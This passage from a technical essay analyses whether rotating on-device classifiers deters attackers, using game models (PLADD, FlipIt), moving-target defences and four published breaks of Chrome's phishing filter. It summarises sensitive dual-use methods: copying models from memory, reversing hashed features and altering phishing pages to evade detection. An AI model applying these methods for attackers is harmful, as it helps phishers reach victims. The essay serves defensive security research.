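Some attackers want to spread propaganda, embarrass the maker or get one message to one person. For them, A can still be what they would pay for a day of a working attack. Deterrence adds less as A rises. An attacker who values a day at $2,000 instead of $200 recovers the cost of a $500 break in six hours. The defender would have to rotate every 2.25 days, which pays only if R is below $22,500. As A grows further, e/A shrinks towards zero and the condition becomes R < D·d. In the running example, this lowers the R the defender can afford from $45,000 to $20,000, and the defender can only try to rotate before the attacker breaks each new model.

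An immediate reward for success has a similar effect. Suppose a working attack is worth $300 to the attacker as soon as it exists, perhaps as a demonstration, and $200 a day afterwards. The attacker then needs to recover only $200 of the $500 from later use, so the threshold falls from 4.5 days to three. If the immediate reward is at least $500, rotation deters the attacker only if it replaces each version before the break is ready.

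Even that may fail against an attacker who needs only one success. If break times are exponentially distributed, work already done does not bring success any closer, so a new version does not set the attacker back. The average wait for the first working attack is two days whether the defender rotates daily or never. Rotation shortens how long the attack works, but this attacker may need it for only an hour. If every break instead takes exactly two days of work, rotating every two days does keep this attacker out.

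*When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) studies a defender who cannot deter the attacker. In its main model, attacks have zero cost, and the attacker always starts a new one as soon as it sees a reset. Each attack takes a random time to succeed. A defender who knew the distribution of that time could calculate the best fixed interval between resets, but the defender in the model has to learn from experience, and sees an attack only if it succeeds before the next reset.

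The defender learns more from longer intervals. If the defender waits ten days and the attack succeeds on day three, they can work out what would have happened with any shorter interval. But if they wait two days and see no attack, they don't know what would have happened with a longer one. Zheng and colleagues' method therefore starts with the longest candidate interval and rules out intervals as evidence against them builds up. For a fixed list of intervals, the total extra loss from not knowing the best one in advance grows only logarithmically with the number of resets, so the average extra loss per reset tends towards zero.

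Learning of this kind needs many observations. Zheng and colleagues have in mind services such as Facebook, which could quickly pool data from thousands of similar account thefts. The maker of a client-side classifier usually ships the same model to everyone, so a break that affects a million users provides only one measurement of d. Weekly releases would yield at most 52 measurements a year, so the defender would have very little data for choosing an interval in the early months.

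## The view that a new version helps only if it makes the attacker's knowledge useless

The models so far assume that every release takes the attacker d days and costs e to break, whatever the defender changed. But ordinary retraining leaves the attacker's programs and methods usable. On the third view, how much a release helps depends mostly on how much of this knowledge it makes useless. A release that leaves all of it usable may delay the attacker by only a few hours.

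### Takes and morphs

A game called PLADD, short for Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender, distinguishes releases that destroy the attacker's knowledge from those that don't. Jones, Outkin and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built it by extending FlipIt and described it in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (2015). An attack takes a random time to succeed, and a trained attacker, meaning one who has succeeded before, tends to need less time than an untrained one.

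The defender can either take or morph. A take regains control of the resource but leaves the attacker's training and any attack in progress intact. A morph regains control, cancels any attack in progress and returns the attacker to the slow, untrained state. Jones and colleagues expect a morph to cost more than a take. Each attack costs the attacker a fixed amount to start and a further amount for every day spent on it. As in FlipIt, both sides measure costs in days of control.

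Ordinary retraining is close to a take, because the parameters change but the attacker reruns the same programs at cost e. A morph would also change the file format, the features the model reads or the keys that protect it, so that the attacker's cost would be closer to E again.

Retraining only partly matches a take in PLADD. An attacker who is halfway through a search for fooling inputs has to restart it when the parameters change, whereas a take would not interrupt it. But a half-written extraction program is as useful after retraining as before, and writing it probably takes longer than the search.

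### How often the defender has to move

Jones and colleagues judge a defence by what it costs to drive a rational attacker out of the game. They prefer this to looking for an equilibrium, because an equilibrium can leave the defender with losses that no real system owner would accept. They prove that takes alone can always drive the attacker out if the defender makes them often enough, though the defender may not be able to afford to.

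Suppose the attacker's time to success follows an exponential distribution with rate λ per day, so that the average is 1/λ days. Let s be the cost of starting an attack and c the running cost per day, and let the defender make a take every T days. An attack succeeds within any one interval with probability 1 − exp(−λT). On average, then, T/(1 − exp(−λT)) days pass between the start of an attack and the take that ends the attacker's control. The attacker spends 1/λ of those days working and holds control for the rest. The profit is zero when

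T/(1 − exp(−λT)) = s + (1 + c)/λ.

(The PLADD paper prints a rearranged form of this equation with a plus sign where its own derivation requires a minus. The slip is worth knowing about, because in one of the paper's numerical examples the printed form would make the interval almost three times too long.)

Morphs change the calculation in two ways. The attacker starts untrained every time, so λ is lower, and each morph cancels the attack, so the attacker pays s in every interval whether or not the previous attack succeeded. If the defender only makes morphs, the profit is zero when

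T = s + (1 + c)(1 − exp(−λT))/λ.

An attacker with s = 0.5 and c = 0.5 who earns $200 a day from a working attack, as in the running example, pays $100 to start and $100 for each day of work. This attacker succeeds at an average rate of one attack a day without training and ten a day with it, or one every 2.4 hours.

The equations give a take about every 0.65 days or a morph about every 1.74 days. In the 1.74 days between morphs, the attacker works for 0.82 days on average and controls the resource for 0.91, which exactly covers the cost of starting (0.5) and the cost of working (0.41). Since one morph keeps the attacker away as long as about 2.7 takes, it is better only if it costs less than 2.7 times as much as a take.

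Suppose a working attack costs the defender $10,000 a day. Takes at $10,000 each would cost $15,400 a day, more than the attack itself. Morphs at $15,000 each would cost only about $8,600 a day, even though each one costs 50% more than a take. At the $50,000 per version assumed in the running example, neither would save the defender money.

The result depends heavily on how much of the attacker's knowledge a morph makes useless. The table below varies only the average time from a morph to a working attack. The costs are fixed, and a trained attacker always needs 0.1 days on average.

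| Average time to success after a morph | Morph needed every | Worth of a morph in takes | Most a defender losing $10,000 a day can pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 day (nothing forgotten) | 0.65 days | 1.0 | $6,500 |
| 0.2 day | 0.79 days | 1.2 | $7,900 |
| 1 day | 1.74 days | 2.7 | $17,400 |
| 10 days | 9.96 days | 15 | $99,600 |

In the last row, even a $50,000 version is worth shipping, because releasing one every ten days costs about $5,000 a day, half of what the attack would cost. A defender with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a few releases that each set the attacker back by a week or more than with many that each set the attacker back by an hour.

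Cheaper attacks strengthen this conclusion. In the example with a one-day reset, if automation cut the cost of starting an attack from $100 to $10, the defender would need a take every 3.8 hours or a morph about once a day. Both schedules would be more expensive than before, but a morph would be worth about six takes instead of 2.7.

### All or nothing

A morph is stronger than a take but costs more. Jones and colleagues found that a defender usually does best by relying on one or the other, rather than using takes with an occasional morph. They calculated the cheapest deterrence schedule for many combinations of costs and attack speeds, with and without morphs. Over large parts of the range, the best schedule used no morphs even when they were available. Past a threshold, it switched abruptly to using morphs almost exclusively, though the switch was less abrupt when attacks cost far less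 than the defender's moves.

The example with a one-day reset suggests a reason. Adding one take to a cycle of morphs lets the defender stretch the cycle from 1.74 days to about 2.4, a gain of about two thirds of a day. A defender who used only takes would get about 0.65 days from each. A take therefore adds roughly the same time with or without morphs, so the defender should use either only takes or none, depending on whether takes are good value. If takes cost $10,000 each, the defender should use only morphs when they cost $26,000 each and only takes when morphs cost $28,000.

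In two of the paper's examples with the same costs, the defender's best strategy depends on how long an untrained attacker needs. In both, a morph costs three times as much as a take, and a trained attacker needs ten days on average. If the untrained attacker needs 100 days, the defender should morph every 42.7 days and never take, which preserves 93% of the value of full control after costs. If the untrained attacker needs only 20 days, the defender should take every 5.5 days and never morph, which preserves 82%.

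Jones and colleagues then let the defender space takes unevenly. Assuming exponentially distributed attack times, they searched over the parameters and still found no case where a mixture of takes and morphs was best. When they instead assumed that every duration up to some maximum was equally likely, a mixture was best in one of their examples, with a single take between morphs. So the all-or-nothing rule usually holds in this model, but not always.

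The shape of the distribution also affects when the attacker should start. If success is always likelier sooner than later, starting at once is best. Waiting can be better if, for example, every attack takes exactly three quarters of the interval between takes. An attacker who starts at once then controls the last quarter of each interval. One who waits a quarter of an interval succeeds just after the next take and controls almost all of every second interval, with half as many attacks. This works only because a take doesn't cancel an unfinished attack, as a morph would.

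A defender can't choose the right policy from these results without measuring how fast attackers are before and after they learn. Jones and colleagues found that, of all the parameters, those two speeds and the costs of the two moves had the largest effect on whether morphs were worth having, and they call for models calibrated on real data.

### What would count as a morph

In PLADD, a morph makes the attacker's knowledge useless by definition. In practice, the defender learns how much a change set the attacker back only after making it. A new file format breaks the attacker's extraction program but leaves them with whatever they know about which changes to a phishing page lower its score. If the defender instead changes the model's features, the extraction program may still run, but the attacker has to work out which features the model now uses and how to change them. Either kind of change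 takes the defender more work than retraining, because the defender has to send new code to every device along with the new parameters.

Changing keys is a weaker case than it appears. Many moving target defences hide a random secret and change it from time to time. For example, most operating systems use address-space layout randomisation, which puts parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Jones and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that reshuffling the layout repeatedly at most doubles an attacker's effort compared with shuffling it once. Reshuffling only stops the attacker from ruling out wrong guesses, as they could with a fixed secret. An attacker who holds the device may not have to guess. If their program copies the decrypted model from memory, it still works after the encryption key changes, so the change is a take even if the defender thought it was a morph.

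In PLADD, the defender can also repeat the same morph forever, and the attacker never remembers a configuration from before the last one. A real attacker keeps old programs, so a maker who cycles through five file formats would reset the attacker's knowledge at most five times. After that, each change takes the attacker only the time needed to recognise which format has come back. To keep resetting the attacker's knowledge, the maker has to invent new formats, and may run out of new designs long before running out of new parameters.

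### Making many versions cheaply

If full redesigns take too many resources to repeat, a defender might hope to get some of the same effect from variants, which are new versions made from an existing model with less compute than full retraining. The attacker would still know the method but not which of many models they face.

*Morphence-2.0*, whose pools of models expire after a set number of queries, makes its variants in three steps. It adds random noise to the parameters of a trained base model, which moves the boundary between classes. It retrains each noisy copy on its own altered version of the training images (for example, rotated or shifted) to restore accuracy and make the copies differ. Then it trains some of the copies on adversarial images to make those copies more resistant to attack. A detector checks whether each input looks unlike the training data. Suspicious inputs go to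 the hardened copies and the rest go to the ordinary ones, and the most confident model in the chosen group gives the answer.

The defender can't replace pools faster than they can make them. *Morphence-2.0* expresses this as a condition on the stock of finished pools, which must last longer than it takes to produce the next one:

pools in stock × queries per pool × time per query > time to make a pool.

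If a pool takes an hour to make, a query takes ten milliseconds and one pool is in stock, each pool has to answer at least 360,000 queries. A stock of ten would allow 36,000 each for the first hour, but by then the defender would have used up all ten and made only one more. Over the long run, production time limits how often the defender can switch pools, regardless of the initial stock. Likewise, if the defender rotates by the calendar, T can't stay below the time it takes to produce a version unless the defender produces several at once.

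The experiments used five pools of ten models, each replaced after 1,000 queries. They were run on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Against a strong attack that searches for the smallest change that fools a model, a single model trained on attacked images classified none of the altered digits and about 1% of the altered photographs correctly. The pools classified at least 92% of the digits and about 45% of the photographs correctly. On ordinary images, the pools lost little or no accuracy at the detector's looser setting, and about four percentage points on the photographs at the stricter one.

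These results overstate the defence's strength if the model runs on a user's device. For that attack and two others, the attacker had the parameters of the base model but not those of the pool, so the results measure how often an attack on the base model carries over to the models in the pool. Someone who copies an app gets the whole pool and the detector that chooses between its members, and can look for an input that gets past all of them. The random noise makes the exact pool hard to reproduce, but an attacker who has the file doesn't need to reproduce it.

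A fourth attack did target a deployed pool, using only its answers to queries. When the experimenters replayed the successful images against later pools that had wholly replaced the first, about 87% of the digits no longer worked, but about 79% of the photographs, which are harder and more realistic images, still did.

Query limits also fail on a device, because the maker can't count queries to a private copy. A counter inside the app wouldn't help, since the attacker could reset it or run the model without it. The maker could keep the count on a server and require the server's approval for each answer, but that would remove most of the reasons for putting the model on the device.

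### A different model on every device

Rotation gives everyone the same new model, so the attacker's phone holds the same model as every victim's phone. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes to remove that advantage by having each device train its own variants, which no other device has. Its intended use is in cars that recognise road signs. Each car arrives with a factory model, adds random noise to the model's parameters and retrains the result while the car's computer is idle, for instance when charging overnight.

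Making 20 variants of a road-sign model took about 45 minutes on a small computer board built for running neural networks. Training from the noisy factory model took 11 to 18 passes through the training data, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch.

In tests by Song and colleagues on three sets of images, attacks built on the original model still fooled a single new variant 7% to 17% of the time, and larger alterations to the images carried over more often. The team therefore used a vote among several variants. With 20 variants, the car correctly identified up to 98% of attacked images of road signs. Disagreement among the variants also revealed about half of the attacks when there were three variants and more than 90% when there were 20.

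Disagreement between variants also produces false alarms. On the set of small photographs, the strictest rule, which raises an alarm if a single variant gives a different answer, flagged more than a fifth of harmless images. For road signs, the rate could be held to 4% with almost no loss of protection, but the car would still ask the driver about one clean sign in 25. Browser users would soon ignore a phishing warning that appeared on one harmless page in 25. Running 20 models is also slow, although the car could often stop early and used between three and eight on average, depending on the confidence required.

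Song and colleagues exclude the theft of the victim's own variants from the attacks they consider, because it would require physical access to the car, and someone with that access could cut the brakes. The assumption that the attacker lacks physical access also suits phishing, because a phisher normally doesn't hold the victim's phone. Giving each user their own variants is a real improvement over shipping one model to everybody.

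Suppose, in the running example, that a phishing page tuned to the attacker's own variant also fooled 17% of users' variants, the highest of the three rates for images. The variety would cut the defender's loss from $10,000 a day to $1,700 and the attacker's income from $200 to $34, without any new release. At $50,000 per version, a release would then have to prevent more than 29 days of attack to recover its cost, but only a release at least every 17 days or so would deter the attacker. Adding deterrence would therefore cost the defender more than it saved.

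The defender's savings depend on that 17% rate, which comes from attackers who targeted the factory model and made no allowance for the variants. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the factory model and the training data and knows the method, so the attacker could run the same retraining. An attacker could make 50 variants, search for an alteration that fools nearly all of them and expect it to fool most of the variants on victims' devices. If the rate rose to 80%, the defender would again lose $8,000 a day.

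Training on the device has other drawbacks for a phishing filter. The training data would have to go to every device, where the attacker could read it, and the training would drain phone batteries. The maker also couldn't test every variant before it went into use. A maker could avoid some of these problems by producing the variants centrally and sending a different one to each customer. Song and colleagues call this a weak form of moving target defence if the models then stay fixed.

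### Attackers who expect variety

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested attackers who allow for the defender having several models. They attacked several moving target defences with altered descriptions of Android and Windows programs, and they report high levels of evasion on both platforms, even for an attacker who starts with very little information.

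Rashid and Such's weaker attacker sees only the verdict on each program, malware or harmless, and doesn't know that the system uses several models. The attacker submits a set of programs, records the verdicts and uses them to train substitutes for the hidden models. They found that 100 programs or fewer could be enough for a high rate of evasion. Their stronger attacker has the original training data and needs no queries to build substitutes.

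Before trying anything on the real target, the attacker trains several substitute models of different kinds instead of one. The attacker alters a piece of malware until it evades one substitute, undoes any change that would stop the program from working, and then tests it against the others. The attacker submits it to the target only if it evades a set share of them, such as three quarters. An alteration that fools many different models is likely to fool an unseen one too. The new strategies raised evasion rates by up to 50% compared with earlier ones that made no such check.

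In a second approach, the attacker adds features from harmless programs to the malware, a few at a time, and checks whether the verdict changes, without using substitutes. Rashid and Such limit the number of queries in this attack because some of the defences replace their models after a set number of queries, and a long run of similar queries could reveal the attacker. They also showed that an attacker can sometimes work out how the defence changes, including some of its settings, from the pattern of its answers.

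These attackers had less access than someone attacking a client-side classifier, who could copy at least one genuine variant, query it without limit and perhaps collect more variants from other devices. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Rashid and Such worked with lists of features, such as which system functions a program calls, and their check that the malware still works applies only to those lists. Building a working program to match takes further effort. Still, an attacker who planned for variety succeeded, even though variety was supposed to make this kind of attack unreliable.

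### When the features set the price

One alteration can fool many different models, probably because the models take the same inputs and learn to rely on the same signs. If a sign is easy to fake, faking it works against all of them.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured this for phishing. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features, such as the form of its address, its security certificate, the age of its domain and its traffic. Each feature is marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They trained four kinds of classifier, from a simple weighted sum of the features to large collections of decision trees. On unaltered sites, all four were 93% to 97% accurate.

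Next they scored each possible change by difficulty. Moving a surface feature one step towards legitimate, for example by changing where a page's links lead, counts as one unit because a phisher can do it within a day. Moving the domain's age or traffic one step counts as four because such changes take weeks. They then took 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught and computed the lowest-scoring set of changes that would get each site past each classifier. They searched every combination totalling up to 18 units, so the scores they found are true minimums under these rules.

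The median evasion cost was two units for each of the four classifiers. In the lowest-cost evasions, each classifier's three most-changed features accounted for between 82% and 96% of all changes.

Allagan and colleagues add a short proof. If at least half of the phishing sites that a classifier catches could pass after only the cheapest change, the median cost of evasion can't exceed the cost of that change. Swapping in another classifier for which the same holds won't raise that limit, so the defender has to change the features or make them harder to fake. The proof is close to a restatement of its own assumption, as they more or less concede, and it doesn't rule out a classifier that relies less on cheap features. Their measurement is stronger evidence, because four very different kinds of model, each with no restriction on how it used the features, ended up with the same median.

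This is discouraging for rotation. Replacing a weighted sum with a collection of decision trees is a bigger change than retraining on new data, yet it did not change the attacker's typical effort. A defender who paid R for it would have bought a take. The argument has a gap, though, because Allagan and colleagues measured the effort of evading each classifier separately and did not check whether a site altered to pass one would pass the next. An attacker might have to make a different two-unit change after every release. Under their scale that is a day or two of work, so d would still be short, but not zero.

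Removing features helped only when it removed all the ones that were easy to change. One set of eight features favoured those that are slow to change, such as domain age and traffic, but still included the site's certificate, which a phisher can get free in a day. The median cost of evasion remained two. When the rules also stopped the attacker from making the slow-to-change features look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of phishing sites could not evade the tree-based classifiers within the budget. For the sites that still could, the median cost did not change.

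The researchers estimated the prices themselves, and they changed entries in a table rather than live pages. They tested other price scales, and they rely on the order of the prices. It is hard to dispute that surface features are cheaper to change than the rest. The rules also favour the defender in one respect, because the attacker may remove suspicious signs but not add misleading ones.

Features that cost money to fake also impose a continuing expense on the attacker, whereas a morph sets them back once and its benefit fades as they learn. Suppose the filter in the running example started to weigh the age of a site's domain, and the attacker had to spend $100 a day on older domains to get past it, even if they knew exactly how it worked. Their income would fall from $200 a day to $100, and they would need five days instead of 2.5 to recover the $500 cost of a break. The defender could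 then deter them with a release every seven days, at about $7,100 a day, whereas before the change deterrence cost more than the attack.

A classifier on a phone is limited mostly to surface features, such as a page's address, code and appearance, which are available when the page loads. To find out the age of the page's domain or how much traffic it gets, the phone has to ask a server, which usually reveals which site the user is visiting.

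## Chrome's phishing filter, broken in successive designs

For years, Chrome's phishing filter relied on surface features of this kind, namely a page's address, code and words. In three studies, published in 2016, 2020 and 2023, researchers evaded the filter on every page they tried, and a fourth study followed its updates from 2019 to 2023. Together, the studies give rough figures for the computing time needed for a break and for the rotation period of a real product. The figures for a break exclude labour, which none of the teams recorded.

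### Two thousand rules

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied the filter in Chrome 45, when the browser had over a billion users. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It had 2,130 rules. Apart from a constant, each rule combined one to four features, such as the presence of a password box or a particular phrase, and its contribution was its weight multiplied by the values of its features. If x is the sum of all the contributions, then

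score = exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)),

and Chrome treated a page as phishing when the score was at least 0.5, which means when x was at least zero.

Google stored each feature as a hash, a code that is easy to compute from text but impractical to reverse. An attacker can still hash a long list of likely words and addresses and look for matches. Liang and colleagues found 1,009 different features. They read 14 directly from the program and recovered 801 of the other 995 by matching. That gave them 1,807 complete rules and parts of another 196, so only 127 rules stayed completely hidden.

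They write that the matching took "a dozen of hours", but the times they list for the separate searches add up to nearly 26 hours. Trying combinations of letters took about 16 of those hours. A search through ordinary text in seven languages took 8.8 hours and recovered 292 of the 432 word features. They considered that enough to get past the filter, so an attacker with only that goal could have stopped there.

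They then altered 100 recent phishing pages by adding features that lower the score or removing features that raise it. Both methods worked on all 100. No page needed more than five features removed, and the average number of additions was between two and four, depending on the type of feature. Six additions to a copy of one bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Google's engineers had expected such attacks to be limited or expensive, because a disguised page would no longer convince its victims.

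### What the attacker learned once

Much of this work would not need repeating after an ordinary update. Liang and colleagues had to find the scoring function inside a very large program and work out how the rules combine. They identified seven kinds of address feature and twelve kinds of page-structure feature, learned how the filter turns words into phrases, and wrote scripts to read the weights and hashes from memory. All of this belongs to E and stays useful as long as Google keeps the same format.

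For a new model in that format, the attacker reruns the scripts and matches the hashes again. The hashing they describe uses no input that changes between versions, so a feature has the same hash in every model that contains it, and an attacker who kept the old list would only need to match the features that Google had added. Google could mix a new random value into the hashes with each release, but the browser would have to hold that value too, so the attacker could read it and run the same word lists again.

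### The same design in 2020

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined the filter 27 major versions later, in version 72 of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. They again found 2,130 rules and 995 hashed features, again split into 563 for addresses and links and 432 for words. They did not compare the features one by one, but the identical counts suggest that Google had not changed the rules.

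They took their candidate words and links from real phishing and legitimate sites instead of general text. This recovered 878 features in 12.3 hours of computing, compared with 801 in 25.7 hours for the earlier team, by their count. The halved time does not measure e, because the new team's 12.3 hours were part of a first break. Liang and colleagues had withheld their data sources for safety, so the new team had to assemble its own. But it started with a published account of how the filter works, which attackers normally have to discover in a first break.

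Lei and colleagues started from 3,000 phishing sites, and the filter detected 305 of them. They altered those 305 under three assumptions about what the attacker knows: the rules and their weights, the rules alone, or neither. In all three cases, every page got past the filter, and altering a page took less than a second of computing on average. Screenshots of the altered pages matched those of the originals exactly.

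The case where the attacker knows the rules but not the weights matters most for rotation, and the researchers included it because Google may update the weights often. The attacker makes a change, checks the new score and keeps the change if the score fell. Depending on how suspicious the page looked at first, this took an average of 4 to 14 feature changes, compared with 1 to 5 for an attacker who knew the weights. An update that changes only the weights would therefore require a few more changes and a fraction of a second per page. The attacker needs the current model to obtain scores, but can get it from any updated browser.

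They also tested the altered pages on TrafficLight, Bitdefender's phishing filter, which had detected 32 of the 305 originals. It still caught all 32 when the best-informed attacker had altered them, 16 when the attacker knew only Chrome's rules, and six when the attacker didn't know the rules. The likely reason is that a well-informed attacker makes a few changes tailored to one model, while an uninformed one makes many changes that also affect other models. A phisher who expects a new version could therefore alter a page more than the current version requires and hope that it also evades the next one. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from two different products rather than successive versions of one, and it covers only 32 pages.

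Two of their defences need no retraining. One removes rules that help the attacker. When they switched off a group of overlapping rules, an attacker who didn't know the rules needed about 3,000 changes instead of 1,300 for the most suspicious pages, but only 221 instead of 212 for pages just above the threshold. The filter's verdicts on 15,000 legitimate sites stayed the same.

The other defence, Pelican, compares each page with a list of phishing pages that the filter has caught recently. It recognised all 915 altered pages. The defender can add pages to the list continuously without making a new model. Its acknowledged weakness is that an attacker can prepare the altered page in private and never expose the original, which is easy with a client-side classifier.

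### A neural network instead of rules

Liang and colleagues proposed a deep neural network as the remedy, arguing that an attacker could copy it and still be unable to work out which changes to a page would affect its classification. Google later added a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page, and three of the 2016 authors helped break it.

*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that receives the screenshot shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels and gives one score for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing page. As in other attacks on image classifiers, an attacker can calculate from the parameters alone which pixels to change and in which direction. Contrary to the earlier prediction, the attacker does not have to understand the network's features.

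The one-time work was considerable. The team had to find where the browser loads the network and copy the 3-megabyte model from memory. Its compact format does not support the calculation, so they rebuilt the model in one that does. They also had to devise a way to turn changes in the tiny image into changes on a full-size page that still worked. Most of this work would remain usable if Google retrained the network and kept its format.

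All 135 phishing pages that the network had detected got past it after they were altered. Altering each page took 10.7 minutes on average, on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The attack on the tiny image took about 88 seconds of that, and nearly all the rest was spent fitting the result to the full-size page. When 23 computer science students looked for signs of tampering, they could barely tell the altered pages from the untouched ones, flagging 34% of the former and 33% of the latter.

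Twenty of the 135 pages also had to get past the older rule-based model. The team used the 2016 method for those, and it still worked. This is the clearest sign in the four studies that an attacker's knowledge can outlast several updates. However, Miao and colleagues do not report how much of the matching they had to repeat, so the effort needed to reuse the method is unknown.

They tested two defences. After further training on 50 of the altered pages, the network detected all 85 others. Without retraining, smoothing each screenshot to remove fine noise allowed the network to detect 92 of the 135. They recommend that Google periodically train the network on new attacks.

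Both results concern pages made for the old network. The team did not attack the retrained network or report how it classified harmless pages. An update of this kind could make a phisher's existing pages useless overnight, but the benefit might not last. If the same method worked on the new network at the same speed, one processor could rework all 135 pages in about 24 hours, and ten processors could do it in less than three.

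### How often Google changed the models

Pourmohamad and colleagues followed the filter from Chrome 79 to Chrome 108. They found that the browser downloads the models and their thresholds separately from its own updates, so Google can replace either without releasing a new version of Chrome. A defender could use a channel like this to rotate models very frequently.

Google doesn't seem to have used it that way. The team retested the rule-based model whenever they saw it change, covering six versions between September 2019 and April 2023. If they caught every change, Google replaced the model about every 260 days on average. Lei and colleagues had reported daily retraining, based on Google's own earlier description of its servers. Either that practice had ended or most of the retrained models never reached users' devices.

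With a rotation period of 260 days, the time it takes to break each new version hardly matters. An attacker who needed a week, including labour, would have a working attack 97% of the time, and one who needed two months would have one 77% of the time.

The threshold also changed. It was fixed at 0.5 until September 2020, when Google began sending it with the model. It went to 0.9, then to 0.2, and later back to 0.5. Lowering a threshold takes very little work apart from checking for false alarms, and it can catch pages that had only just passed. The bank page from 2016, which scored 0.2784, would have been flagged at a threshold of 0.2 if its score had stayed the same.

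The attacker can respond with almost as little effort. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to x = −1.39 instead of x = 0, so the attacker has to lower x by a further 1.39. In the model that Lei and colleagues examined, an attacker could trigger 67 rules that each lowered x by two or more, so one more rule would usually have been enough.

Some of the filter's failures had nothing to do with the model's parameters, so a better-trained model would not have prevented them. In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues visited 300 known phishing sites, and on 34% of them Chrome never completed a classification. The most common identified cause was that the model failed to load. In other cases, Chrome stopped because reading the page's features took more than half a second.

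The filter also missed most of the pages it examined. The paper reports a detection rate of 14%, which it attributes in one place to the May 2020 test and in another to the last of the six models. Either way, at least 86% of phishing pages passed without any deliberate evasion. This limits what both sides can gain, because an attacker who breaks the filter gets through only the one page in seven it would have stopped, and a new version can restore no more than that protection.

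When the browser detects a phishing page, it reports the page to Google, which may add it to a blocklist that other browsers use, so one detection can protect more people than the visitor. To measure this, the team put up harmless imitation phishing sites. In May 2020, they reported some directly to Google, and only one of the 175 they left unreported reached the blocklist. In April 2023, they reported none, and only 10% of the ordinary login pages were on the blocklist within an hour, but about half were within a week. None of the 70 sites that hid the login form behind another step were ever blocked. Evading the filter may therefore give a phisher who would otherwise be caught days of extra visits from other people.

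### What each kind of update costs the attacker

The four studies allow a rough estimate of what an attacker has to redo after different kinds of update. The times below include only computing time.

| What Google changes | What the attacker has to redo | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Push each page's score further down | Under a second per page |
| The weights of the rules | Rework each page using the new scores | Under a second per page |
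| The features, in the same format | Extract the model, match the hashes and rework each page | About 12 hours with no earlier matches to reuse |
| The weights of the image network | Extract the network and rework each page | About 11 minutes per page |
| The type of model | Find, extract and convert the model, and devise a new attack | Not measured |

The first four changes are close to takes, which leave the attacker's training intact. Only the last resembles a morph, and Google made one such change in the period these studies cover, when it added the image network. Even then, the old method still worked on the old model, which Google had kept.

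Some of the processor time also grows with the number of page designs, whereas the running example has a single e for each version. At 10.7 minutes each, 1,000 different designs would take about 178 hours of processor time after every update to the image network. A phisher who puts the same design on many sites needs to run the computation only once per update.

The computing costs very little. If a rented machine costs $1 an hour, matching the hashes costs about $12 and reworking 135 pages costs $24. The e of $500 in the running example would then leave about $460 for labour, or four to five hours at $100 an hour. That seems plausible if the scripts run again without trouble. If each update led to a 40-hour week of debugging, e would be about $4,000, and the attacker would need 20 days of a working attack to recover it instead of 2.5. With a week added for the break itself, deterrence would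 require a new version about every 27 days. The four studies don't rule out either value of e, and 260 days between versions is far too long to deter the attacker in either case.

None of these teams measured e directly, which would have required one team to break two successive versions with the same tools and record its hours. The researchers also had access to Chromium's source code, so they could build modified copies of the browser and watch the filter at work. A filter inside a closed program would probably take more work to break the first time. Teams that fail to break a filter also have less to publish, so success in all three papers is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The 2016 and 2023 papers share authors, so they aren't fully independent.

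### The filter since 2023

None of the four studies tested the filter after 2023, so their figures may be out of date. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, in *PhishLang* (2026), still cite the 14% detection rate when discussing Chrome. They built a browser extension that runs a small language model on the user's device and reads the parts of a page's code where signs of phishing tend to appear, such as forms, links and scripts. The model needs 74 megabytes of memory and about 0.4 seconds per page. They report that the extension detected 91.4% of new phishing sites, more than twice the rate of the next-best tool they tested.

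If that result holds up in wider use, Chrome's low detection rate was not an unavoidable consequence of running the filter on the device. Breaking a filter that stops 91% of phishing pages exposes users to about 6.5 times as many pages as breaking one that stops 14%, so each day that an attack works harms the defender more and benefits the attacker more. Like a larger user base, this favours rotation as long as the break delay stays the same.

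Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also tested 16 kinds of evasion and made six changes to counter the ones that worked. They published both the model and the code, so an attacker has nothing to extract, and the extension's security depends entirely on how hard the model is to fool.

Google's newer defence, the tech support scam detector that Bawa, Lim and Lu described in 2025, leaves the final verdict to a server, so an attacker who copies the on-device model can test only part of the system in private. How much this adds to e depends on which pages reach the server. In the older filter, the browser reported only the pages that its own models had flagged, so an attacker who got past the copied models also avoided the server's check.

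## What extraction costs on other devices and how automation changes it

Chrome's filter is an unusual target because most of the browser's source code is public. Makers of other apps usually publish only the finished program, and some also encrypt the model. Both practices make extraction harder, but surveys of Android apps suggest that copying a model often takes only hours.

### Copying models from Android apps

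Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained a machine-learning model. Of those, 602 (41%) shipped the model without encryption. Extracting a model from one of these 602 apps takes little more than downloading and unpacking the app, both the first time and after every update. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores.

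The researchers then ran 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models with a tool that searches memory for the decrypted model. They could start the machine-learning function in only 29 of the apps, and they recovered models from 18 of those, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). For many of the other 53, the obstacle was unrelated to encryption, such as needing a local phone number or bank account. Someone attacking one particular app could obtain an account, and would probably need to do so only once.

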